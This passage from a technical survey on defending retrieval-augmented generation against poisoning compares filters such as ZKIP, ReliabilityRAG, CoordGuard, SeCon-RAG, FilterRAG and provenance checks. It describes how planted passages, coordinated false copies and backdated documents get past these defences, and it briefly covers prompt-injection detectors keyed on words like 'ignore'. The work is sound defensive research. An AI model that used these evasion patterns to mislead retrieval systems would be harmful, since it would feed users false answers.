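Even the misinformation label doesn't identify the false passage. If four passages repeat an old error and one corrects it, the correction may have the highest score. Labeling pairs of passages would at least show which ones contradict the correction. A planted passage identical to an honest report will still get the same label as the report, so the rule can't avoid the trade-off described earlier in such cases.

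The planted-falsehood test gives a rough idea of how the rule might perform. If the filter could remove a passage only when Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the set as misinformation, it could have acted on 52% of the altered sets. It would therefore have missed at least 48% of the planted passages, even with perfect scores. At most 3% of the clean queries could have lost a passage, whereas the highest-score rule removes one from every query. If the filter could also remove passages from sets labelled "no conflict", the minimum miss rate would fall to about 20%, but the filter could then remove the passage about laptops. It therefore makes sense to check the "no conflict" cases instead of always allowing or always blocking removal.

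Uncertainty will be common, since even the best model tested gets the type wrong 30% of the time. Two signs of uncertainty are that no type is clearly more probable than the others and that the label changes when the passages are shuffled. A builder can test the second with one more cheap request. For eight of the eleven decision models, sending the least confident quarter of queries to Gemini 3.8 Flash was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from using Gemini for every query, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

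If it is still unclear whether a passage is legitimate disagreement or false information, and there is no other evidence, the filter should probably keep the passage and have the model attribute the claim to its source. Unless attacks are frequent, most lone dissenting passages are likely to have been written in good faith. An operator who thinks a false answer would do much more harm than a missing one may reasonably remove the passage instead.

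It makes sense to predict the query's type before running the leave-one-out test, because the operator can skip the test and save k generations if the filter would keep every passage anyway. Half the queries in CONFLICTS were of the two types for which the filter keeps everything, although the share in ordinary use is probably lower.

### An ambiguous query, worked through

Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, and the system retrieves three passages about the basketball player, one about the professor and one with the false year. The model answers that the basketball player was born in 1963, although one source gives 1998, and that the professor was born in 1956. These scores are invented:

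| Passage | Stability $s_i$ | $\Delta H_i$ | Score $A_i$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basketball player, 1963 (each of three) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Professor, 1956 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Basketball player, 1998 | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.35 |

ZKIP's highest-score rule would remove the passage about the professor and keep the false year. A threshold of 0.30 would remove both.

Now suppose the system first uses a decision model to predict the type, and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to complementary information and 0.30 to misinformation. If the filter follows the most likely label, it keeps all five passages. The professor stays in the answer, but so does the planted claim, 1998. This is still better than losing a correct answer.

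The filter can do better if it groups the passages by the person they describe and predicts the type within each group. The professor's group contains one passage, which contradicts nothing, so the filter keeps it. The basketball player's group contains three passages that give 1963 and one that gives 1998. If the model labels this group as misinformation, the filter may remove the passage that gives 1998, because that passage's score of 0.35 exceeds the threshold. The final answer then gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor.

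Grouping works only if the false passage makes clear which Michael Jordan it is about. If it gave only a name and a year, the model might treat the year as a third person's birth year and keep the passage. An attacker could leave out the details on purpose, so when the filter can't match a passage to a known reading of the name, it should hold the passage for checking. Grouping also doesn't help when one passage about the basketball player is right and the other three are wrong, because the correct passage would look just like the false one.

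### Planted opinions

The main objection to this rule is that planted opinion pieces would benefit from an exemption meant for honest ones.

One reply is that suspending removal loses little protection, because an output-change filter offers little on questions of opinion anyway. Kumar and colleagues leave opinion manipulation out of ZKIP's scope for this reason. An answer that presents each side with its source also gives a planted passage less influence than an answer that adopts the passage's view, although the planted view still appears.

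The exemption needs to cover only the output-change score. The operator can still run other filters on an opinionated passage's text and check the passage's source.

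## Checking a flagged passage against its source, its date and further evidence

The removal rule in the last section holds some passages for a further check, which needs information from outside the model's answers. An operator can find out who published a passage and when, whether independent sources support it, and whether a new search settles the matter. Researchers have tested versions of most of these checks on their own, but apparently never on passages that an output-change filter had already flagged, so their effect on ZKIP's false positives is unknown.

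### Agreement weighted by source reliability

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rank as a sign of reliability. Its designers built it for web search, where an attacker usually finds it harder to reach the top result than the tenth. In Kumar and Sahaym's comparison, its contradiction filter removed 42% of benign passages.

The language model first answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops any passage that yields the answer "I don't know". Every pair of remaining answers then goes to a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. If the NLI model gives contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the system links the two passages. The links form a contradiction graph, and the system looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them. If several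 sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages. The language model writes the final answer from that set.

In a presentation of the method, Shen and colleagues use a question about the best-selling smartphone in the United States in 2023. The system retrieves five passages, and the last two are planted:

| Rank | Answer from this passage alone |
|---:|---|
| 1 | iPhone 14 |
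| 2 | iPhone 14 |
| 3 | iPhone |
| 4 | fakePhone |
| 5 | fakePhone |

Two sets tie for the largest in the graph: passages 1, 2 and 3, and passages 1, 2 and 5. The second set is possible only because the graph doesn't link passage 5 to passages 1 and 2, although its answer plainly conflicts with theirs. The tie-break makes up for the missing links by choosing passages 1, 2 and 3.

Rank matters only when there is a tie. If the top result is the survey that lists the Amazon as longer than the Nile, and four lower-ranked passages list the Nile as longer, the largest consistent set contains those four and the filter removes the survey. Shen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a variant that would give each passage a reliability weight and choose the consistent set with the greatest total weight. If a government agency's safety notice had a weight of 0.50 and contradicted four forum posts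 with weights of 0.10 each, the notice would win by 0.50 to 0.40. The same rule would remove an accurate forum post that contradicted a mistaken agency, so it would protect established sources that dissent at the expense of obscure ones that do.

They did test a different use of weights, for sets of 50 passages. The system draws two passages at a time, 20 times, and a passage's probability of being drawn falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. It then looks for contradictions between the 20 resulting answers. If no irrelevant passages have been dropped first, the passage ranked 50th has only about a 2% chance of being drawn. This helps keep out a planted passage with a low rank, but it can also keep out the only passage that gives the right exception. In a test with Mistral-7B, a planted passage ended up in the selected set on 61.4% of queries when it ranked first and on 0.8% when it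 ranked last.

When there is no attack, the basic method reduces accuracy little, if at all. With ten passages, GPT-4o-mini answered 66.0% of Natural Questions queries correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 66.6% without it. Two smaller models did slightly better with it, perhaps because it dropped passages that didn't contain an answer. When Shen and colleagues replaced the top result with a poisoned passage on RealtimeQA, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 45% to 70%. With Mistral-7B, it increased the median time per query from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

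These tests count one answer per question as correct, so they don't measure what happens to other valid answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a coherent majority without contradictions, which may not exist for ambiguous queries or questions with several valid viewpoints. They expect the method to favour the view of the highest-ranked documents in such cases, but their algorithm chooses the larger side and uses rank only when the sides are equally large. They propose detecting when there are several strong consistent sets, then either summarising each one or asking the user what they meant. For opinionated and disputed-fact passages, this would be a much better use of the contradiction graph than choosing one side.

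The method's mathematical guarantee has the same gap, because it counts every contradiction detected between two benign passages as a mistake by the NLI model and requires such mistakes to be rare. If eight of ten passages are benign, the probability of a mistake must be below about 6% per pair. When honest sources really disagree, the detected contradictions are correct, and the guarantee no longer applies.

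### Why copies should count once

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if each source could have been wrong without the others. Suppose one report in ten gets a fact wrong in the same way. Three reporters who checked the fact independently would all make that mistake one time in a thousand. Three newspapers that reprinted the same agency story would all make it one time in ten, so the second and third add no evidence.

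Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested what happens when a defence counts copies as separate sources. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a language model wrote three passages that supported the same false answer in different words. At least one passage reached the top five results on 94.1% of queries across four runs, and all three did on 52.9%, making up a majority of those results.

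The next defences tested were RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. Because the answers in this test were short, both methods reduced to choosing the answer that most passages gave. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time when one planted passage was retrieved, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Without a defence, the overall rate was 57.6%. Accuracy on clean queries also fell from 32.8% to 21.6%, a far larger loss than in ReliabilityRAG's original tests. The simplified version and the smaller retrieved set may explain some of the difference.

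Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, looks for groups of passages that resemble both each other and the question. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between two passages and $s_i$ is passage $i$'s similarity to the question, the strength of their connection is

$$W_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\min(s_i, s_j)$$

The minimum requires both passages to be relevant. CoordGuard links pairs whose connection is unusually strong for that query, then scores each linked group by its internal similarity, relevance and size. In its most aggressive mode, it removes the highest-scoring group whenever one exists.

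CoordGuard reduced attack success to 16.7%, but it also removed passages from about 90% of clean queries, and accuracy on clean queries fell to 19.2%. Honest passages about the same fact also look like a coordinated group. In 80% of the clean queries where accuracy fell, the removed group contained all the passages that supported the answer. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates beforehand wouldn't have helped. A gentler mode that acts only on unusually high scores kept clean accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

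Like other filters that look for similar passages, CoordGuard tends to remove well-supported passages and can't remove one with no link to any other. Dissenting passages are still at risk, because a link reflects a shared subject more than a shared claim. When the three planted passages each gave a different wrong answer, they still formed groups on 94.4% of queries. An honest passage on the Amazon's length could easily be grouped with the passages it contradicts.

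When checking a flagged passage, groups of similar passages are better used to count support than to decide what to remove. Suppose four articles repeat an old error from the same encyclopedia entry and a fifth corrects it. If the four count as one source, the correction is no longer outnumbered. But similarity can't establish that the four have a common origin. The operator would need to compare publishers, agency credits, cited studies or upload accounts. Li and colleagues recommend combining their method with checks of provenance and content.

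Keeping one representative of each group in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a single planted passage can still mislead the model, however few votes it gets. When Li and colleagues tried variants that kept a group's central passage or filled the gaps with lower-ranked passages, attack success rose to between 45% and 49%.

Corroboration also fails for facts that only one source would be expected to contain. No second document will confirm the shop's 14-day return limit for laptops, because the shop recorded it in only one document. In a private collection, a lack of independent support is weak evidence that a passage is not genuine.

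### Requiring two filters to agree

Another way to protect honest passages is to remove only those that fail two different tests. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed their *SeCon-RAG* defence this way because they thought existing filters were too aggressive and discarded useful content.

A language model first extracts each document's entities, the relations between them and the document's apparent purpose. The system then applies two filters and removes only the documents that both flag. One filter clusters the documents by their embeddings. The other uses a language model to compare the extracted structure with that of a few human-verified documents, and flags a document if the similarity is too low.

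If two filters each wrongly flagged 10% of benign documents and their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a document would cut the false positive rate to 1%. If they made the same errors, the rate would stay at 10%. Requiring both flags would also miss more planted documents, because two independent filters that each catch 90% of them would both flag only 81%.

The two filters are most likely to wrongly flag the same passage when it is out-of-distribution. A specialist report, for example, may differ from the verified documents and also lie far from the centre of its cluster. Si and colleagues write that their clustering filter targets documents packed too tightly around a centre, but their formula selects documents with similarity at or below a threshold, which are further out. If the code follows the formula, both filters select unusual documents. A builder should check which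 rule the code follows before relying on the method.

The second stage removes retrieved documents that contradict the question, other evidence or the model's own knowledge. It could therefore remove honest updates and disputed-fact passages that the more cautious first stage had kept.

Si and colleagues emphasise higher accuracy and lower attack success, but neither result shows that SeCon-RAG achieves its design aim of removing fewer benign passages than other filters. Li and colleagues reran a version of the method that split the retrieved passages into two clusters and kept the more consistent one. The planted passages formed that cluster, so the attack still succeeded on 40.7% of the queries that retrieved a planted passage. This is weak evidence about the original method, because the version they tested doesn't follow its two-filter rule.

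### Registered documents and trustworthy dates

A provenance check tests whether a document is on the operator's approved list. The result doesn't depend on what the document says, so the check can fully protect an opinionated or unusual passage from being wrongly flagged, but it can't distinguish an honest document that isn't on the list from a planted one.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used British building regulations to test a filter that withheld text from any document not on a list of official documents. The list recorded each document's name, source and hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Without a defence, planting five passages per question had produced the attacker's value, such as a wrong minimum width for an escape stair, on 33 of 150 questions.

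The provenance filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, although it passed He's preregistered test by only 0.36 percentage points. A variant that handled the system's knowledge graph differently lost 32 points. One would also expect no loss on clean questions when every useful document is on the filter's list. This kind of filter produces false positives when its list is out of date.

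To test that case, He left a genuine amendment off the list and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The filter withheld the amendment's text, as it would have withheld a planted document. Accuracy didn't fall measurably, but only because the amendment's wording reached the model another way. LightRAG, the system under test, also stores descriptions of entities and relationships in a graph, without recording which document they came from. These descriptions contained the amendment's wording in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. Planted text also reached the model through them. A system that retrieves only passages would probably have lost the amendment.

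He recommends indexing documents, including official amendments, only after they have been admitted through an authenticated and logged process. Someone then has to confirm that an amendment is real only once, instead of at every query. This suits collections with an owner, such as regulations and company policies, but not the open web, where most honest publishers will never be on an approved list.

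Where registration is impractical, the operator can label sources by credibility instead of excluding them. This leaves honest passages in place, but some attacks may still succeed. In one cited experiment, credibility labels cut the success rate of an attack on a knowledge graph from 89.2% to 45.7%.

Checking dates can keep a filter from wrongly rejecting a passage that disagrees with the others only because it is newer. For example, of the two identical reports that name Mira Murati as OpenAI's chief executive, one is genuine and the other was planted a year later. If the planted copy keeps its original date, the system can detect that later passages supersede it. If the attacker gives it a new date, the text looks current, so the operator should also record when the system first collected each document. That record exposes a backdated document, but not a new falsehood with an accurate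 date.

False text can also be written as an update, and He's system repeated fabricated amendment notices in all 18 answers that tested this. A recently dated passage therefore shouldn't be removed just for being different, but its date isn't evidence that it is true. Age shouldn't count against a passage either, unless the fact can change. For example, a 1990 biography is good evidence of when someone was born.

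Identifying the right date can be hard even without an attacker. One test included two questions about which legal instrument a value belonged to, and the system failed to name the right one in either case. Storing the edition and the rule's effective date as separate fields is safer than leaving the model to infer them from the text.

### Searching for decisive evidence

All the checks so far use documents the system has already retrieved. If those documents are mostly planted, or contain only half of a genuine dispute, the missing evidence may be elsewhere in the collection. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) describes a method that searches for that evidence instead of voting on the retrieved documents.

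The system lists the competing answers and the facts each one depends on. It picks an unresolved fact that would distinguish between them, then writes a search query for a record that would settle it. After reading the results, it may use what it learned to search once more. It then answers with citations or says it can't determine the answer. Under a final rule, the system withholds any answer that doesn't cite an authoritative record, or a chain of two records, that supports it.

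If the question is who runs OpenAI, searching for it again would mostly return more pages that name a chief executive, including any copies of a page planted by an attacker. A search for the board's statement of 17 November 2023 instead targets the event the answers depend on. The attacker's pages must then outrank the real statement on a query they weren't written for, and adding copies doesn't help if they all rank below it.

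Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 cases about fictional people, archives and vaults, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Each case began with a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that supported the same false answer. The collection also held a decisive official record, which was not in this initial set. Half the cases needed one search. In the other half, the first record named an archive or rule that the system had to use in a second search.

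The main comparison was with the same model writing ordinary search queries. Both methods could make two searches and read three results from each:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Correct, one step | Correct, two steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Socrates-RAG | 45 of 48 | 0 | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Ordinary search queries | 38 of 48 | 1 | 24 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| RobustRAG, no further search | 0 of 48 | 48 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
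| TrustRAG, no further search | 0 of 48 | 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The two search methods and TrustRAG gave no answer in the remaining cases. RobustRAG and TrustRAG could not have answered correctly here, because the documents they received didn't contain the right answer.

Most of the benefit came from doing any search. Socrates-RAG's structured method added seven correct answers, all in two-step cases (p = 0.039). In most of its wins, it searched for the archive or rule named in the first record, while the ordinary queries kept combining broad terms and found more planted copies. The structured method used nearly twice as many output tokens and took about 25 seconds per question, compared with 16.

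Every case in the test had one right answer and one document that proved it, and the test did not measure false positives or honest disagreement. No such document exists for a disputed river length or a question about congestion charges. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often a decisive record exists on the open web. The method is most promising for honest passages that report a recent change, because there is often an official announcement. It could also help with an ambiguous question if it searched for the person or event each passage describes, but it currently looks for a single answer.

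Retrieving more passages can also restore accuracy after a filter has removed an honest passage. When CoordGuard had deleted a benign group of passages from a clean query's results, Li and colleagues filled the gaps with relevant passages from deeper in the search results. Accuracy on these queries rose from 14.5% to 27.9%, compared with 21.9% without any filter. These deeper results contained no planted passages. When the researchers put the deleted planted passages back among them, refilling by relevance selected planted passages again.

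### An order of checks

Failing to confirm a passage doesn't show that it is false. The defence proposed by He included an NLI model that compared each answer with its cited evidence. In the main experiment, the model never found a contradiction, only claims it couldn't confirm, but the system withheld answers because of those unconfirmed claims. Configurations with this check refused 69% to 80% of poisoned queries and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. A filter that removed every unconfirmed passage could make the same mistake.

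A sensible sequence therefore lets a passage stay as soon as one check gives a good reason to keep it, and otherwise moves on to the next. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence. The costs come from the separate studies, on different hardware and models:

| Order | Check | Extra cost | Reason to keep the passage |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this version of the document registered? | A lookup | The operator has approved it |
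| 2 | Which passages are newer, by the operator's own records? | A lookup | It is newer, from a known source, and the fact is one that changes |
| 3 | Do the opposing passages share an origin? | About 33 milliseconds to group similar passages, plus a metadata lookup | The apparent majority is really one source |
| 4 | What does each passage say alone, and how reliable is its source? | One generation per passage, or 0.3 to 0.4 seconds in Shen and colleagues' tests | It belongs to a consistent set with a reliable source |
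| 5 | Does a new search find decisive evidence? | Up to two searches and about 25 seconds | An independent or official record supports it |

Checking a flagged passage's source helps little on the open web, and looking for further evidence helps little with questions of opinion. An operator can skip any check that doesn't suit the collection or the question.

The shop's laptop policy would pass the first check if the shop had registered the document, and no model would need to run again. The genuine report about Murati would probably go through several more checks, because four older passages contradicted it and a planted report could be just as new. The fourth check might settle the matter if the publisher was reliable. Otherwise the system would have to search for OpenAI's announcement, which would confirm the report. If the search found nothing because the news was only minutes old, the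 system could still give both names, with the date and source of each.

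## Training a filter on weak labels

The builder has to choose the order in which to run the checks in the last section. With weak supervision, the builder would instead turn each check into a rule, apply the rules to thousands of unlabelled passages, and train a filter on the combined results.

Kumar and colleagues suggest weak supervision but don't test it. No later work seems to have tried it on an output-change filter, though the literature is growing quickly and some may exist. The technique is about ten years old, so we can work out how it would apply here and where it would probably go wrong.

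### Rules that vote or abstain

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method in *Data Programming*. Instead of labelling examples by hand, an expert writes labelling functions, which are short programs that each look at an example and either vote for a label or abstain. If 1 stands for poisoned, −1 for benign and 0 for abstaining, then for a passage x each rule $\lambda_j$ gives

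$$\lambda_j(x) \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

The rules can contradict each other, and none of them has to be right every time. A poisoning filter could use rules like these, which nobody has tested together:

| The rule applies when | Vote | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the passage changes the answer a lot | Poisoned | The only passage with a needed fact |
| The passage contradicts a registered document | Poisoned | An honest correction |
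| The publisher is unknown | Poisoned | Much of the open web |
| The operator has registered the document | Benign | A false document that got through registration |
| The query asks for an opinion | Benign | A planted opinion piece |

A rule abstains when its condition doesn't hold. For example, the registration rule says nothing about a document that isn't registered.

### Accuracy without true labels

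Data programming first estimates each rule's accuracy, using only how often the rules agree with each other, whereas a majority vote would count all the rules equally.

Suppose three rules vote on every passage, their mistakes are independent, and each is as accurate on poisoned passages as on benign ones. Rules 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, rules 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and rules 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. If all three are better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these figures. Let $a_{ij}$ be the rate at which rules $i$ and $j$ agree, and let $c_{ij} = 2a_{ij} - 1$. The accuracy of rule 1 is then

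$$\alpha_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}}\right) = 0.90$$

The same calculation gives 0.80 for rule 2 and 0.70 for rule 3. With more rules, some of which abstain, Ratner and colleagues look for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable.

The estimated accuracies are used to turn the votes on each passage into a probability that it is poisoned, and an ordinary classifier then learns from these probabilities. A passage with a probability of 8% is treated in training as 8% poisoned and 92% benign. The classifier can use features that none of the rules look at, so it can also judge passages on which every rule abstained. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), who turned the method into software in *Snorkel*, tested it on medical text. All 33 rules abstained on one sentence about magnesium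 and a muscle disease, but the trained network classified it correctly.

In Snorkel's tests, models trained on weak labels came within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets. Most of those tasks were easier than detecting planted passages in that the text itself contained the answer, such as whether a sentence claims that a drug causes a disease. The text of a passage often doesn't show whether someone planted it.

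Two simplifying assumptions in the basic 2016 model also fit poisoning badly. The first is that both labels are equally common. Planted passages are usually rare, so a builder would have to supply a realistic base rate. The second is that each rule is equally accurate on both labels. When 99% of passages are benign, agreement between rules mostly reflects how they behave on benign passages and is weak evidence of how many planted ones they catch.

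Ratner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding unlabelled data improves the classifier at the same rate as adding hand-labelled data. One condition is that, once the votes are known, nothing else about an example helps to predict its true label. Suppose the rules vote the same way on honest corrections and planted ones. More data then won't help the classifier tell them apart, whether or not the condition holds. If it holds, nothing else about the examples can separate them. If it doesn't hold, for example because the publisher's history would separate them, the proof no longer applies, and the classifier still can't learn from the training labels to use that history.

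### Three votes on one passage

The calculation for a single passage is easiest to follow using odds. A rule's likelihood ratio is how many times more often the rule applies to planted passages than to benign ones. If removing the passage changes the answer a lot for 60% of planted passages and 6% of benign ones, the ratio is 10. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the passage is benign.

Suppose that one passage in 100 is planted, so the odds start at 1 to 99. All the ratios in this example are invented:

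| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of being planted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any evidence | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Removing it changes the answer a lot | 10 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Its source is unknown | 3 | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| The query asks for an opinion | 0.3 | 9 to 99 | 8% |

Two of the three rules flag the passage as suspicious, but it is probably honest. The main attraction of this approach for reducing false positives is that an influence flag, which would have removed the passage under ZKIP, becomes one piece of evidence among several.

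Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the rules are independent among planted passages and among benign ones. Suppose the builder adds a fourth rule, also with a ratio of 10, based on how much the model attends to the passage. If it applies to exactly the same passages as the first rule, it adds no information and the correct probability is still 8%. Multiplying by 10 again would wrongly give odds of 90 to 99, or 48%. If the two rules overlap only partly, the multiplier should be between 1 and 10, perhaps 1.5, which would give 12%.

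Correlated rules do even more harm when each rule's accuracy is estimated from how often it agrees with the others. In *Snorkel*, Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten rules, five of which always vote the same way and are right half the time. The other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent rates the first five as 100% accurate and the other five as 50% accurate. Snorkel therefore looks for correlated pairs of rules and accounts for them, which took about 15 seconds for 100 rules and 10,000 examples.

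The ratios can also depend on the type of question. Honest passages change the answer more often on opinion questions, so an influence flag with a ratio of 10 on factual questions might have a ratio of 2 on opinion questions. This would lower the final probability in the table from 8% to about 2%. A builder should estimate the flag's ratio separately for each type of question if there is enough data. The original method also lets the builder declare that one rule tends to correct another's mistakes, which is roughly what a rule about question type does for an influence flag.

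### What ZKIP's signals can teach a classifier

The closest evidence on how well such a filter might work comes from the supervised classifiers that Kumar and colleagues trained on Natural Questions. Weak labels would contain errors, unlike the correct labels used to train those classifiers.

The classifiers used eight features of each passage:

- its position in the search results;
- its similarity to the question;
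- its distance from the other retrieved passages;
- the similarity between the answers with and without it;
- the entropy differential;
- three measures of whether removing it brought the answer closer to the correct one.

The released code can leave out the last three, which need the correct answer, but the paper gives no results for that version.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Neural classifier |
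|---|---:|---:|
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 0.377 | 0.732 |
| Precision: share of flagged passages that were poisoned | 0.442 | 0.531 |
| Recall: share of poisoned passages flagged | 0.614 | 0.792 |
| Specificity: share of clean passages left alone | 0.536 | 0.581 |

The AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks poisoned passages above clean ones. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of passages that are poisoned, which was about 37% judging by the other figures in the table. The logistic regression was therefore no better than random on this measure. The neural classifier clearly was, perhaps because it could combine features in ways that the regression's weighted sum can't.

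The filter flags so many clean passages that its precision would be very low in ordinary use. If one passage in 100 were planted, about 98 of every 100 passages it flagged would be clean. A stricter threshold would help, but the filter would then miss more planted passages. A filter trained on weak labels, without the three features that require the correct answer, would probably do worse.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier on passage text alone, using pairs of gold passages and poisoned rewrites. On Natural Questions, its precision was about 0.85 and its recall about 0.23, which implies that it flagged roughly 4% of the gold passages. On the medical collection NFCorpus, it caught nearly half the poisoned passages but also flagged about a quarter of the gold ones.

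The trained classifier needn't use the same features as the rules, so a builder could run leave-one-out once on the training passages and then deploy a classifier that reads only passage text. That would avoid the k+1 generations for every query, but detection from text alone catches fewer than one in four of these planted passages on Natural Questions. The classifier would also learn from every honest passage that leave-one-out had wrongly flagged.

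### FilterRAG and its trained version

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare a filter that uses one rule with a filter trained on several features. The first, FilterRAG, is based on the idea that an attacker fills a planted passage with words from the target question and the false answer. A small language model answers the question from one passage alone. FilterRAG then finds the words in the passage that resemble words in the question or that answer, and calculates

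$$\text{Freq-Density} = \frac{\text{number of times these words occur in the passage}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

It discards passages that score 0.2 or more.

Short, direct answers can fail this test. Suppose someone asks "What is the return period for laptops?" and a shop's help page contains the line "The return period for laptops is 14 days." Even if "the", "for" and "is" don't count as matches, the other five of the line's eight different words do, so the score is 0.63. FilterRAG would discard the line if the retriever returned it as a separate passage.

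The trained version, ML-FilterRAG, adds three features: perplexity, the probability the small model assigned to its answer, and the total count of matching words. Edemacu and colleagues trained a separate tree-based classifier for each benchmark. They took PoisonedRAG's five planted texts per question, had GPT-4o write five more in the same way, and used half of them for training with an equal number of clean texts. The labels are therefore known, as in the ZKIP experiments, so this isn't weak supervision either.

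The following table gives the share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The last three columns are under attack:

| Benchmark | No attack | No filter | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 91.3% | 4.2% | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 85.9% | 16.0% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| Natural Questions | 83.1% | 10.8% | 75.6% | 81.1% |

On all three benchmarks, the trained filter comes closer than FilterRAG to the accuracy measured without an attack. Edemacu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to clean texts that the filters removed, and say that FilterRAG removed them more often. Their explanation is some evidence that combining features reduces false positives, but they don't give a false-positive rate for either filter.

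The test also favoured the filter, because two of the four retrieved passages were always planted and the attack was the same kind as in training, apparently on the same questions. In a second test, the attacker knew how the retriever worked. FilterRAG again removed every planted passage on HotpotQA, but GPT-3.5's accuracy was only 72.1%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The filter scores each passage separately, so changing the planted passages shouldn't affect which other passages it removes.

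### Shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, even if that difference is unrelated to poisoning. One example is the Kumar and Sahaym scorer mentioned earlier, which missed nearly 99% of poisoned passages at its normal threshold. In their medical collection, planted passages were mostly 37 to 50 words long and clean ones were longer, so length alone separated the two groups perfectly. The scorer used length as a feature, and at first it caught every planted passage and flagged no clean ones.

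The filter failed when the planted passages were about as long as the clean ones, because it had learned to treat short passages as likely planted and passages of ordinary length as likely clean. Retrained without the length feature, it missed between 3% and 20% of planted passages, depending on the version of the test, and ranked the passages better. A tree-based classifier trained on all the original features, including length, missed none, so the failure wasn't inevitable with those features.

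The planted passages in that test still began with the target question, as PoisonedRAG's normally do. When neither length nor the question distinguished them from other passages, every version of the scorer, including the tree-based classifier, missed at least 99% of them. The near-perfect first result was therefore almost no evidence that the scorer could recognise false content. FilterRAG's score may also depend partly on passages repeating the question, but Kumar and Sahaym couldn't determine whether the passages in its evaluation did so.

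In this case the shortcut caused missed attacks, but it could also cause false positives in a collection where clean passages share the trait. A scorer that has learned to flag short passages, for example, would be a poor choice for a shop's help pages, which are often short. Kumar and Sahaym's reference detector, which does little more than look for the question's wording in the passage, is one example of this problem. It flagged at most 3% of clean passages in the general, medical and legal collections, but 30% in the financial one.

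Weak labels make shortcuts harder to avoid because the rule that assigns the labels may itself rely on one. If a rule labels a passage "poisoned" whenever it repeats the question, the classifier will learn to do the same, and it will score well on a test labelled by that rule. Snorkel's users are supposed to have a small hand-labelled set for development and another for the final test. For this kind of filter, both sets need honest passages with the suspicious traits, such as short ones that repeat the question, and planted passages without them.

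### Rules that mistake the unusual for the false

Suppose a builder writes three rules that vote "poisoned": one for emotional language, one for passages unlike the rest of the retrieved set, and one for passages that contradict the majority. Each rule sounds reasonable, but all three would vote "poisoned" on a newspaper column in favour of congestion charges if the other four passages were neutral explainers that described the benefits as doubtful.

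The three rules would often make the same mistake on the same honest passage. If the model assumes that their errors are independent, it will count their agreement as evidence that they are accurate, and it may lower its accuracy estimate for a rule that labels the passage "benign" based on the newspaper it came from. The trained filter would then learn that forceful arguments are poisoned. That could be worse than ZKIP, which flags a column only if it changes the answer, because the trained filter could also remove columns that would not have changed it.

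Detecting correlations between the rules would stop the model from counting the same evidence three times, but it wouldn't reveal that the evidence was misleading. Someone has to read honest passages of this kind and either write rules that label them "benign" or let the existing rules abstain. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) calls the design of labelling functions important but understudied, partly because it takes so much human effort. It mentions Nemo, a tool that selects examples for the rule writer to examine. A builder could instead select opinion columns, specialist reports and corrections by hand. Another tool, Snuba, generates rules automatically from a small labelled dataset, which seems risky here because a rule about length would have looked excellent on the medical collection.

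### A parallel in prompt-injection detection

Detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to take control of the model) have a similar problem. In the tests by Jin and colleagues described earlier, PromptGuard flagged more than half of HotpotQA's benign documents. Such errors occur partly because detectors learn to react to words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", wherever they appear. The NotInject test set checks for this using harmless prompts that contain such words. Adding similar harmless text to the training data can reduce the errors.

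The equivalent for a poisoning filter would be a set of honest passages that look planted. Some of these passages already exist, such as the search results for the opinion queries in CONFLICTS and the one-sided ProCon arguments in *MillStone*. Training a filter on many such passages labelled benign should make it less likely to treat a strong opinion as a warning sign. The set should also include benign passages that change the answer, because an output-change filter removes them.

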